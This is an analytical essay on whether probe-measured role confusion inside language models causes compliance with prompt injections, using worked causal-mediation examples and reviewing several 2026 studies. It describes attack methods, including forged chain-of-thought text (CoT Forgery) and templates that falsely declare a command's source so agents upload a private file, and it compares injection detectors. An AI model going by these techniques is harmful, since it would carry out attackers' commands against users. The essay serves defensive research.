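# Whether shifts in a language model's internal role representation cause its compliance

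## How a representation can cause compliance or merely accompany it

A large language model reads text from several sources, including standing instructions from the company that deploys it, requests from users, and web pages or files it may open while working. It should obey some of these sources and treat the others only as information. Researchers can estimate from a model's internal activity which source the model represents a piece of text as coming from, and the model's obedience to the text tends to rise and fall with that estimate. This correlation alone does not show whether the representation causes the obedience.

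Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a web page in which someone has put a command that looks as if the user wrote it. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, represent the command as coming from the user, and the model carries it out. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reported this pattern and interpreted it as a causal sequence in which the disguise changes who the model represents as the speaker, and that change makes the model obey. But the disguise could instead have moved the activations towards "user" and, separately, made the model more likely to act on the command by some other route through the network.

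A defence that restores the correct speaker in the activations stops the attack if the disguise causes compliance by shifting the role representation. If the disguise causes the shift and the compliance separately, the same defence corrects the activations but the model still complies.

### Roles, activations and ways to change them

A role is the speaker or source assigned to a stretch of text. Ye and colleagues work with five: system (the deployer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's replies), the model's own reasoning, and tool output, which includes web pages. The provider's software labels each stretch with a role tag, a special marker that outsiders should not be able to write. Roles carry authority, so system text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. Prompt injection is the failure in which a model obeys text from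 a source that has no authority to instruct it. An attacker who cannot write the tags can still choose the wording, so experimenters vary features of the text, called cues, such as writing style or a stated speaker.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds to it, so the vector at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). By the middle of the network, the vectors for a command's tokens can hold its meaning, tone and topic and something about who is speaking, all at the same time. Later layers can use any of this information, so disguising a command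 could lead to obedience by two separate routes.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. A role probe predicts a token's role, and Userness is the probability it gives to "user". An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

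To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change the activations. One way is to average the activations under one condition, average them under another, and subtract the second average from the first to get a difference-of-means vector. If the same texts are tagged first as user input and then as tool output, this vector points from "tool" towards "user". Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the text stays fixed. If compliance changes, something along that direction influences compliance. However, the added vector may shift several features together, or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues therefore count successful steering as evidence of influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

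Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations recorded in another. A researcher might record the activations over a disguised command and insert them into a run where the same command appears undisguised. Because the inserted activations come from a real run, the researcher doesn't have to choose how strong to make the intervention. However, the patch also transfers any other information those activations encode besides the role.

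### Chain, fork and mixture

Three causal structures fit the web-page case.

- Chain: cue → role representation → compliance.
- Fork: cue → role representation, and separately cue → compliance.
- Mixture: the cue affects compliance both through the role representation and by another route.

In a chain or a mixture, the role representation is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. In a fork, it is a by-product that may predict compliance well, because both have the same cause, but changing it would not affect compliance.

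*Position* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) describes the same ambiguity for refusal. Activations at some layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, even though a concept in an earlier layer could drive both the activations and the refusal. In the case of the disguised command, wording typical of users might shift the role representation while other components respond to the same wording because, in training, it usually preceded a request that the assistant carried out.

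A related case shows that a readable pattern can have little to do with behaviour. Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps as vectors instead of written sentences. In one such model, Coconut, earlier researchers had found a pattern resembling a search through several candidate paths and concluded that the model reasons this way. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a comparison model on the same curriculum without the feedback loop that was supposed to produce the search, and found the same pattern. They also removed Coconut's intermediate steps at test time. Accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task where the search pattern had appeared, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic.

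### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines a cause's direct effect separately from its effect through an intermediate variable. In its example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease.

The total effect is the difference in outcome between giving the drug and withholding it, when everything the drug influences is free to change. In the web page example, it is the difference in compliance rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the tested text asks) with and without the cue. An experimenter who assigns the cue at random can measure this without looking inside the model, but can't tell from the result alone how the cue affects compliance.

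The drug's direct effect is the change it causes when each patient's aspirin is held at the amount that patient would take untreated. Its indirect effect is the change that results from withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. In a model, we can measure the indirect effect by leaving the cue out of the text and setting the role representation to the value it would have had with the cue. Any compliance this adds came through the representation. A direct path is any route from cue to compliance that bypasses the role representation, even if it runs through dozens of layers.

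These last two quantities are hard to measure in patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but a language model can be run on the same sentence with and without an intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. To find how much of the change passed through one component, they left "nurse" in the text and gave that component the value it had taken with "man". *The Hydra Effect* (2023) states the general principle that intervening on a network's activations is intervening in a causal model in the formal sense, since the researcher sets a variable and lets the effects propagate.

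If the effects are linear, they add up:

total effect = direct effect + (cue → representation) × (representation → compliance)

The product on the right is the indirect effect. The formula can fail when causes interact. For example, a model might obey only if the cue is in the text and the activations also register "user". If the cue always produces the "user" registration and nothing else does, the total effect is 100 percentage points. Adding the cue while holding the representation at its no-cue value does not make the model obey, so the direct effect is zero. Setting the representation to "user" without the cue does not make it obey either, so the indirect effect is also zero. The two effects sum to zero instead of 100 because the model obeys only when both causes are present.

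*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) names the nonlinearity of neural networks as a potential weakness of decomposing a total effect into direct and indirect effects. However, Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects in their gender-bias tests added up to nearly the total. That is encouraging, but researchers would need to check whether it also holds for roles and compliance.

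### A worked example with 200 trials

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 trials include the cue and 100 do not. A trial gives a "user" reading when the model's activations over the command indicate the user role. This happens in 80 of the trials with the cue and 20 of the trials without it, so the cue raises the rate of "user" readings by 60 percentage points.

In the chain, compliance depends only on the reading. The model complies in 90% of trials after a "user" reading and 10% after any other. With the cue, it complies in 72 of the 80 "user" trials and 2 of the other 20, or 74% overall. Without the cue, it complies in 18 of the 20 "user" trials and 8 of the other 80, or 26% overall. The total effect is therefore 48 points. With a direct effect of zero, the formula also gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

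In the fork, the model complies in 74% of trials with the cue and 26% of trials without it, regardless of the reading. An experimenter who sees only the cue and the behaviour cannot tell the fork from the chain.

Pooling all 200 trials and comparing readings also doesn't show whether the representation causes compliance. Of the 100 "user" readings, 80 come from trials with the cue and 20 from trials without it. In the fork, we expect 80 × 0.74 + 20 × 0.26 = 64.4 compliant trials among these, and 20 × 0.74 + 80 × 0.26 = 35.6 among the 100 other readings. Compliance is therefore 64.4% after a "user" reading and 35.6% after any other, a gap of almost 29 points, even though the reading has no influence on compliance. The gap arises because most "user" readings come from trials with the cue, where compliance is more likely.

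In the fork, the gap disappears when trials with and without the cue are considered separately. Compliance is 74% with the cue and 26% without it, after either kind of reading. In the chain, compliance is still 90% after one kind of reading and 10% after the other, with or without the cue.

If the experimenter forces a "user" reading in every trial without changing the texts, compliance in the chain rises from 50% overall to 90%. In the fork, it stays at 50%, the average of 74% and 26%.

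In a mixed case between these two, compliance starts at 18%, the cue directly adds 24 points, and a "user" reading adds 40. The total effect is again 48 points, with 24 from the direct path and 24 (0.6 × 40) through the reading.

| | Chain | Fork | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the cue | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Compliance without the cue | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| After a "user" reading, all trials pooled | 90% | 64.4% | 77.2% |
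| After any other reading, all trials pooled | 10% | 35.6% | 22.8% |
| Gap between readings within one cue condition | 80 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Compliance with a "user" reading forced in every trial | 90% | 50% | 70% |

### Why comparing trials within a condition is not decisive

Based on these numbers, the within-condition gap looks like an easy substitute for intervention, since it needs only a probe and a record of what the model did. It is useful evidence, but it can suggest a causal effect where there is none or miss one that exists.

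If the probe in the chain example mislabels a random fifth of the trials, it labels 68 of the 100 trials with the cue "user", and 58 of those end in compliance (85%). Of the 32 it labels "other", 16 end in compliance (50%). The gap shrinks from 80 points to 35, though the model has not changed. Such errors can also make a pure chain look like a mixture that includes a direct path from the cue to compliance. Among trials the probe labels "user", compliance is 85% with the cue and 50% without it, whereas an error-free probe would show 90% in both cases.

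The opposite error comes from other differences between the texts. In the fork, suppose that half of the 100 texts with the cue state the command plainly and half state it vaguely. Plain texts produce a "user" reading in 48 of 50 trials and compliance in 94%. Vague texts produce a "user" reading in 32 of 50 and compliance in 54%. The totals are still 80 "user" readings and 74% compliance. But compliance is now 78% after a "user" reading and 58% after any other. This 20-point gap arises because plain wording makes both a "user" reading and compliance more likely, not because the reading affects compliance. An experimenter can remove this difference in wording by keeping the command identical across texts, but anything that still varies in the surrounding page can have the same effect.

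### Controls for an intervention

Steering and patching avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the reading and the text does not. They need controls of their own.

A positive control is an intervention that the experimenter expects to change behaviour, included to check that the test can detect an effect. Suppose steering towards "user" leaves compliance at 50%. This would also happen if the experimenter had steered at the wrong layer, over the wrong tokens or too weakly. To check, the experimenter can apply another vector, already known to change compliance in that model, at the same place and at a similar strength. If compliance changes, those explanations become much less likely. If it stays at 50%, the experiment has not tested the role hypothesis.

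A null result is not conclusive, even when the positive control succeeds. Barez and colleagues note that removing information from a model may leave its behavior unchanged, because the model has a second copy of that information or reaches the same result by another pathway.

A specificity control is an equally large intervention unrelated to the hypothesis, such as a random vector of the same length. It guards against the opposite mistake, crediting roles with an effect that any disturbance of that size would produce. If steering towards "user" raises compliance from 50% to 90% and the random vector raises it to 85%, most of the rise probably comes from disturbing the model. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against random components of matched size and also measuring effects on other behaviours. A vector that makes the model comply more with everything, including plain requests from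 the real user, may have changed its general readiness to act rather than its representation of the speaker.

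## The 2026 study that linked role readings to prompt injection

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ye and colleagues asked why models still obey injected commands after extensive safety training. A model might represent the speaker correctly and obey anyway, or it might represent the wrong speaker. Both failures look the same in the output, so the researchers needed a way to read the role from the model's activations.

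### Training a probe on tags alone

A role probe trained on ordinary chat transcripts could learn to detect style instead of role. Transcripts are the obvious training data because all their text already has role tags, but style varies with the tag. Text under user tags is mostly questions and requests, and text under reasoning tags sounds like analysis. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy just by recognising questions. It would then give high Userness to any question, wherever it came from, and an experimenter who applied it to disguised commands would learn only that they are worded like user text.

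To avoid this, Ye and colleagues used text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of text for training language models, and put each passage under each of the five role tags. The five copies contain the same words, so a classifier can't use the words to tell them apart. The copies differ only in the tag and its effect on the activations of the tokens that follow. The probe receives only those later tokens, not the tag.

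Position could also have revealed the role. Many models write their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the answer, so text in the answer slot would always come later in the sequence than text in the other slots. To remove this difference, the researchers put random filler in the reasoning slot before the answer and matching filler at the start of the other copies.

They fitted a separate probe at each layer. CoTness (from "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers) is the probability that a token is the model's own reasoning, and Toolness is the probability that it is tool output. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text held back from training and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. Most of the figures below come from a middle layer.

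They probed four open-weight models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, adds that linear probes separate user from assistant text well in every model tested, but separate the reasoning role in fewer of them. All the roles separate best in gpt-oss-20b, and the CoTness results come from that model.

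### How tags and wording change the reading

CoTness readings for the model's reasoning stayed high when the researchers removed or changed a conversation's tags, even though the probes had learned only the traces of tags. The test used a short conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%. With every tag removed, the reasoning still averaged 83%. With the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness.

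They then took 200 real conversations and compared how the four models represented the users' messages under user tags and under tool tags. A user's message under tool tags resembles a typical injection.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
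| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Switching to tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the tag determined the reading, Userness would have fallen close to zero. The reading of assistant text changed just as little, with 85–98% of the probability still on "assistant" under tool tags.

These experiments change only the tag and not the text, so they directly measure the tag's effect on the reading, which is small. Ye and colleagues conclude that style determines the reading, but "style" here covers everything that distinguishes a user's message from neutral web text, including its topic and the fact that it asks for something. The evidence about style in the narrower sense comes from experiments in which they rewrote the text.

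Position had the strongest influence on the system role reading. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, Systemness (the probability of the system role) approached 100% for the first tokens of each sequence, whatever they were, and declined from there. It was about 5% for the real system prompt. The researchers did not test whether other models behave the same way.

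### How the cues change compliance

The researchers tested behaviour with an attack they call CoT Forgery, which places text imitating a model's own reasoning in a user message. They tried it on six OpenAI models with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0–4% of the requests without the forged reasoning and an average of 60% with it. Compliance rates with the attack ranged from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

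They also tested agents asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of trials, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded in 56–70%.

Forged reasoning adds both a style and an argument for complying, and the researchers tested each separately. Compliance was 60% when the argument was irrelevant to the request and 63% when it was plausible, so the quality of the argument seems to matter very little. When the researchers kept the argument but had another language model rewrite it in ordinary prose, mean compliance across the six models fell from 61% to 10%.

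The rewriting also lowered the forged text's average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29% and raised its Userness from 3% to 63%. Before the rewriting, the forged text had scored higher on CoTness than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%.

The rewriting therefore had a large effect on both the role reading and compliance. Style may not have been the only cause, because a language model that rewrites a paragraph may also change its length, its emphasis and how firmly it states its conclusion. The researchers narrowed down the cause by changing one feature at a time.

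| Version of the forged text | CoTness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five characteristic phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped sentences turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Full rewrite | 20% | 10% |

Replacing a single two-word phrase lowered compliance by 19 points, which is hard to attribute to a change in the argument. The exact figures need some caution, because Ye and colleagues give the CoTness of the full rewrite as 20% in this breakdown and 29% elsewhere. They also attribute the breakdown to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last compliance rates in it match the six-model averages, and gpt-oss-20b complied with more than 80% of the requests in the main test.

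The order of the rows is more informative. Compliance never rises as CoTness falls, which is what we would expect if the reading causes compliance. But a fork can produce the same order. If style affects the reading and compliance by separate routes, an edit that removes more of the style will reduce both more.

### How well the reading predicts compliance

The researchers next compared 626 individual attempts on gpt-oss-20b. They measured the CoTness of the forged text in each attempt before the model had generated anything, then sorted the attempts by CoTness into equal-sized groups. Compliance rose steadily from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

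The 626 attempts behind this gradient consist of the 313 forgeries in their original style and the same 313 after rewriting. Pooling them creates the same problem as in the worked example with 200 trials. The originals have high CoTness and mostly fill the upper groups, while the rewritten versions mostly fill the lower ones. Even if CoTness had no influence on compliance, compliance would still climb from roughly the rate for rewritten texts (about 10%, the mean across the six models) to roughly the rate for originals (over 80% for gpt-oss-20b). Nearly the whole gradient could therefore arise because style affects both CoTness and compliance. Separating the two explanations requires knowing whether CoTness still predicts compliance among texts of the same style.

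The second prediction experiment has a better design, because the command never changes. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 templates, each of which surrounds the same file-upload command with different text:

- 73 state in plain words who the command comes from.
- 42 imitate the chat formats of other models.
- 67 are small variations on such formats.
- 30 are controls that give no role.

The study ran 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b. Each trial placed a randomly chosen template inside one of ten Wikipedia articles, and the study measured Userness only over the tokens of the command.

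The declarations changed the role reading. Templates that name the user as the source make up 24% of the 212 templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. Compliance rose from 2% in the lowest Userness group to 70% in the highest.

The fixed wording rules out differences in clarity or persuasiveness between commands as an explanation. But the model can draw on the template's words as well as the command when it writes its reply. A statement that the command comes from the user could therefore raise compliance directly, even if the model's representation of the command's own tokens played no part.

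### What remains after controlling for the declared role

An appendix to the study addresses part of this problem. If the declared role affected Userness and compliance separately, and nothing else mattered, Userness would not predict compliance among templates that declare the same role. The researchers tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of compliance (the probability that the model complies divided by the probability that it does not). Their estimates give

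log-odds of compliance = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the template declares "user") − 0.64 (if it declares "tool")

with templates that declare "assistant" as the baseline.

The coefficient on Userness has a standard error of 1.30 and is statistically significant (p < 0.001). If Userness is measured from 0 to 1, a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. For a template that declares "assistant", the predicted compliance rate rises from 17% to 56% as Userness rises from 10% to 40%. The standard errors account for many of the 1,000 trials sharing a template.

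The role a template names therefore doesn't fully explain the association between Userness and compliance. This is the study's best evidence that the reading carries information about compliance beyond the named role. But among templates that name the same role, some closely copy a real chat format and others only mention the user in passing. A close copy might raise Userness and separately make the model more willing to act, and the regression doesn't control for closeness. Similarly, in the earlier example, plainly worded commands made both a "user" reading and compliance more likely.

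The declared role still has some power to predict compliance after controlling for Userness (p = 0.025 for "user" and 0.043 for "tool"). This could be because the declaration affects compliance directly, or because the probe is imperfect, as in the earlier example with mislabelled trials.

### The link that no experiment manipulated

Ye and colleagues found that compliance rises with CoTness, and they write that this "confirms the causal pathway" from sounding like a role, through internal confusion, to a safety failure. In an appendix, they call role confusion "the causal mechanism driving prompt injection success". They open their plain-language account by saying that a flaw in role perception drives prompt injection, but in its conclusion they say only that role confusion "is linked to" it.

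The evidence that role confusion predicts compliance is good, but the evidence that it causes compliance is only correlational. In every experiment, the researchers changed the text or its tags, so both the role reading and the behaviour were free to respond. They observed how these changes affected compliance and, for tags, rewritten forgeries and declared roles, how they affected the reading. No experiment altered the model's activations while keeping the text the same, which would have tested whether the reading itself affects compliance.

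The probe reads the activations before the model generates its reply, so the reply cannot have caused the reading. Something else could still have caused both the reading and the reply, and the cue itself is an obvious candidate.

In the study, two different cues, reasoning style and declared source, both shift the role reading in the expected direction and raise compliance. This counts in favour of a causal chain from cue to role representation to compliance, because one shared mechanism is a simpler explanation than a separate direct route for each cue. But training could have created such direct routes, because text that sounds like reasoning and text labelled as the user's were both usually followed by a reply that acted on them.

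The finding about irrelevant arguments is similarly ambiguous. The researchers take it to mean that the model mistakes the forgery for its own conclusions and so does not examine it. But a model would also not examine the forgery if it had only learned to continue towards an answer after text in that style. Mogford's replication included its own interventions, which were inconclusive. Charles Ye has since argued in reply that varying the cue is enough to support the causal claim.

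### The same kind of probe in two other models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared a role probe with four other internal signals proposed for detecting prompt injection. They used two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. For each model, they assembled 2,000 prompts with an injection and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. They counted an injection as successful only if the model's response substantially carried out the injected instructions. By this standard, 800 injections succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

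Gupta and Tembey report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, with ties counted as half. A score unrelated to whether a prompt is an attack gives 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless prompt gives 1. They calculated AUROC separately for successful and unsuccessful attacks. Three of their five signals appear here.

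| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the injected text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Probe for the presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe distinguishes successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it distinguishes unsuccessful attacks from them, clearly on Qwen and by a small margin on Gemma. A probe trained only to detect the presence of an injection does better on the unsuccessful attacks, perhaps because blatant injections are easier for models to both recognise and reject. The role probe's reading therefore has some connection with compliance that the injection probe's reading lacks.

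However, both columns for each model compare attacks with the same harmless prompts, so 0.822 is not the probability that a successful attack scores above a failed one. That probability can be very different. Gupta and Tembey cite a concurrent study of a detector called BASIS, in which a score separated injected from clean prompts perfectly (1.000) but reached only 0.707 for separating successful from failed attacks.

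Gupta and Tembey also measured something different from the original agent experiment. They put the untrusted text in a user message and measured its average Systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of a command inside tool output. The two groups share a method and the general idea that untrusted text becomes dangerous when the model represents it as having more authority than it has. But the newer result is not a replication of the Userness gradient, and Gupta and Tembey describe their version as exploratory. If Systemness depends on position in these models, as it does in gpt-oss-20b, differences in prompt length could also affect the scores.

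The closest precedent in the original study is a smaller test on gpt-oss-20b, with 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave conflicting instructions. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. This ratio scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone.

The choice of attacks could also have favoured the role probe, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that succeeded. The added text presents the injected instruction as authoritative, which might raise Systemness by itself. But these replacements make up about 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and only 7% on Qwen, and the role probe's advantage on successful attacks is much larger on Qwen (0.190 against 0.046).

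The attention measure tracked success best on both models. It records how much certain parts of the network draw on the untrusted text, compared with the user's real task, at the last position before the reply. This result is consistent with the role hypothesis. If role representation affects attention, and attention affects compliance, then attention is closer to the outcome and should predict it better. But the same ranking would appear if attention drove compliance and the role reading only accompanied it. Gupta and Tembey did not intervene on either signal, and they list causal interventions among the next steps.

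## The argument that varying the cue is enough

Charles Ye, the study's first author, defended its causal claim in comments posted as charlescye under Mogford's replication. He accepts that the directions his probes recover are only downstream measurements of the model's role representation. But he claims that role confusion causes prompt injection, and that can be true even if the model never uses the direction a probe recovers. A steering experiment along that direction that leaves compliance unchanged therefore does not refute his claim.

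Ye argues that steering and patching require the vector the model actually uses for roles, which he and his coauthors don't have. They got some good steering results early on, but the results weren't robust.

Ye compares the problem to one in economics. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) wanted to know whether better institutions make countries richer. They couldn't assign institutions to countries, so they used the death rates that European settlers had faced in different colonies. They reasoned that Europeans settled and built lasting institutions mainly where they survived, and that those death rates could affect today's incomes only through institutions. In his version, the cue replaces the death rates, role confusion replaces institutions, and compliance replaces income.

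Ye relies mainly on the experiment that placed one fixed command inside 212 templates, where Userness and compliance rose together. Either role confusion causes the injection to succeed, or success causes role confusion, or some third factor causes both. He excludes the second option because the probe reads the activations before the model generates anything. A third factor, he argues, would have to meet three conditions:

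- It changes with the real role tags when the content stays the same, since the probe learned from that contrast.
- A false statement about who is speaking can produce it.
- It affects compliance.

Ye concludes that any realistic factor meeting all three conditions is either role identity itself or a component of it. The conditions exclude many rival explanations, such as politeness or urgency, which would fail the first condition because the probe's training passages had the same wording under every tag.

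### How an instrument works

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a vaccine prevents flu. Comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people could mislead, because people who get vaccinated may be more careful in other ways. So the clinic sends a reminder letter to a random half of its patients. Of those who get the letter, 60% get vaccinated and 15% catch flu. Of those who don't, 20% get vaccinated and 25% catch flu.

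If the letter can prevent flu only by getting people vaccinated, the 40-point rise in vaccination caused the whole 10-point fall in flu. Dividing 10 by 40 gives 0.25, so vaccination lowered the risk of flu by 25 points among people who got vaccinated because of the letter. This is the Wald ratio, the effect of the instrument (the letter) on the outcome divided by its effect on the suspected cause. Economists call a study like this an encouragement design.

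The calculation depends on four conditions.

| Condition | In the clinic | For a cue | Does random assignment secure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The letter changes how many people get vaccinated | The cue changes the role representation | No, but the experimenter can measure it |
| Independence | Who gets the letter is unrelated to anything else that affects vaccination or flu | Which texts get the cue is unrelated to anything else that affects the representation or compliance | Yes |
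| Exclusion | The letter affects flu only through vaccination | The cue affects compliance only through the role representation | No |
| Monotonicity | The letter puts nobody off vaccination | The cue never moves the representation the opposite way | No |

If the letter also advised people to wash their hands, exclusion would fail. Flu might then fall by 10 points even if the vaccine did nothing, and the clinic would still calculate 0.25.

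Monotonicity is easier to check in language models than in patients, because an experimenter can run the same request with and without the cue and compare the two readings.

Independence is less secure than it appears in the table, because an experimenter assigns a particular piece of text, which always carries more than the intended cue. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that "the effect of variable X" is ill-defined when many different edits could express X. One remedy it lists is to vary the wording and show that the effect is stable. Ye and colleagues did some of this. They wrote 73 different plain-text declarations of the command's source, and they report similar attack success when a different language model writes the forged reasoning. But stability across wordings doesn't establish exclusion, because every wording could affect compliance through the same direct route.

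If exclusion holds, Ye's defence succeeds even with an inaccurate probe. The cue could then affect compliance only through the role representation, so a nonzero total effect would show that the representation matters. A poor probe would only distort the size of the ratio.

### The same data with no effect of the representation

The style experiment provides the figures to calculate a Wald ratio, though Ye does not report one. Rewriting the forged reasoning in ordinary prose lowered compliance by 51 points and CoTness by 50. The ratio is 51/50 = 1.02, so if all four conditions hold, each point of CoTness adds about one point of compliance.

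The ratio of 1.02 is best treated as an illustration, because its two figures come from different sets of models. The fall in compliance is an average over six models, including four closed models whose activations the researchers could not probe, while the fall in CoTness comes from gpt-oss-20b alone. That model complied with more than 80% of the requests before the rewriting. If its rate afterwards was near the six-model average of 10%, its compliance fell by at least 70 points and its own ratio is at least 1.4. The study's breakdown of partial rewrites, which has a lower final CoTness, gives 51/59 = 0.86.

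A better-matched ratio would have the same problem with exclusion. With linear effects, the figures require only that

51 = direct effect + 50 × (effect of one point of CoTness)

and many combinations satisfy this.

| Direct effect of style | Effect of one point of CoTness | Compliance gained through the representation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.02 points | 51 points |
| 25.5 points | 0.51 points | 25.5 points |
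| 51 points | 0 points | 0 points |

In the last row, the model's role representation has no effect on its behavior. Style shifts the representation by 50 points and separately raises compliance by 51. An experimenter would record the same figures as in the first row, and dividing the change in compliance by the change in the representation would still give 1.02.

This limit applies generally to experiments that randomise only the cue. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that randomising a treatment identifies neither its direct nor its indirect effect. For a yes-or-no mediator and outcome, the range of average indirect effects consistent with the data always includes zero. In one of their examples, Brader and colleagues (2008) randomly varied the picture and tone of a news story about immigration. The negative story with a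 picture of a Latino man produced the most anxiety and the most opposition to immigration. Randomisation shows that the story caused both, but not that the anxiety caused the opposition.

Imai and colleagues also propose encouragement designs, but with a second randomisation. The researcher first assigns the treatment at random and then, in part of the sample, randomly nudges the mediator. In the role study, the cue has to be both the treatment and the nudge. Even with two randomisations, the design requires that the nudge affect the outcome only through the mediator.

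Direct effects can also exist when the mediator looks obvious. In a Saudi experiment by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), some men learned that other men were more open to women working outside the home than they had assumed. These men more often signed their wives up for a job-search service, and their wives later applied for more jobs. In *Testing Mechanisms*, Kwon and Roth (2024) rejected the hypothesis that the sign-ups explained the whole effect. They estimate that among couples who would not have signed up whether or not the husband received the information, it led at least 11% of the wives to apply for jobs.

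### Why the three conditions do not establish exclusion

Ye's defence combines two arguments that use different data. The instrument argument needs only the cue's effects on the representation and on compliance. The elimination argument starts from the correlation between the reading and compliance and tries to rule out other causes of it. The exclusion condition is in doubt, so the elimination argument would have to show that the cue affects compliance only through the representation.

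The argument doesn't show this, because the first of Ye's three conditions is too strict. It requires a third factor to change with the real tags. A template that names the user raises Userness and may also raise compliance directly, which would make it a common cause of both. But the template's words don't change with the real tags, so the argument leaves it out.

Ye requires a third factor to vary with the tags because the probe learned only from differences between tags. This limits what the probe could be measuring, but not what could cause the thing it measures. Even if the probe measures role identity perfectly, the template might still act as the cue does in the fork, shifting role identity and raising compliance by separate routes.

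Ye is right that the model's reply cannot have caused an earlier reading. However, the activations may already contain a tendency to act on the command when the probe reads them. If that tendency both shifts the reading and leads to compliance, the reading will still come before the reply.

### Text treated as an instruction, whoever wrote it

A rival explanation also seems to meet all three conditions. A model may represent a text's "instruction status", the degree to which it is an instruction to act on, separately from who wrote it.

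Ye and colleagues explain in their plain-language account that training teaches models to follow user text as commands and to treat text from tools as information. Moving the same passage from tool tags to user tags should therefore raise its instruction status. Falsely claiming that the user wrote a command should also raise the command's status, because users mostly write things they want done. A model that treats a command as an instruction is, almost by definition, more likely to carry it out.

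System and user text both contain instructions, so a probe that distinguishes them must be detecting something besides instruction status. But the comparison that matters most for an injected command is between user and tool text, which normally differ in both speaker and instruction status. A probe trained on that comparison could be detecting either difference, or a mixture of the two.

Whether instruction status is "a component of role identity" is less clear. Ye and colleagues' plain-language account lists how much a token is treated as an instruction among the "downstream effects of role", which makes it a consequence of role rather than part of it. Their paper defines roles more broadly, as encoding ["who is speaking, how to interpret the content, and what to generate next"], and instruction status is a component under that definition.

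Under the broad definition, Ye and colleagues' conclusion is easy to accept but much less informative. It becomes the claim that a model obeys text when it represents the text as something to obey. They set out to show something more specific, that models misperceive roles instead of perceiving them correctly and obeying anyway. If role identity includes readiness to obey, that distinction disappears, because a model that correctly represents a command as coming from a web page and obeys it anyway would also count as confused about roles.

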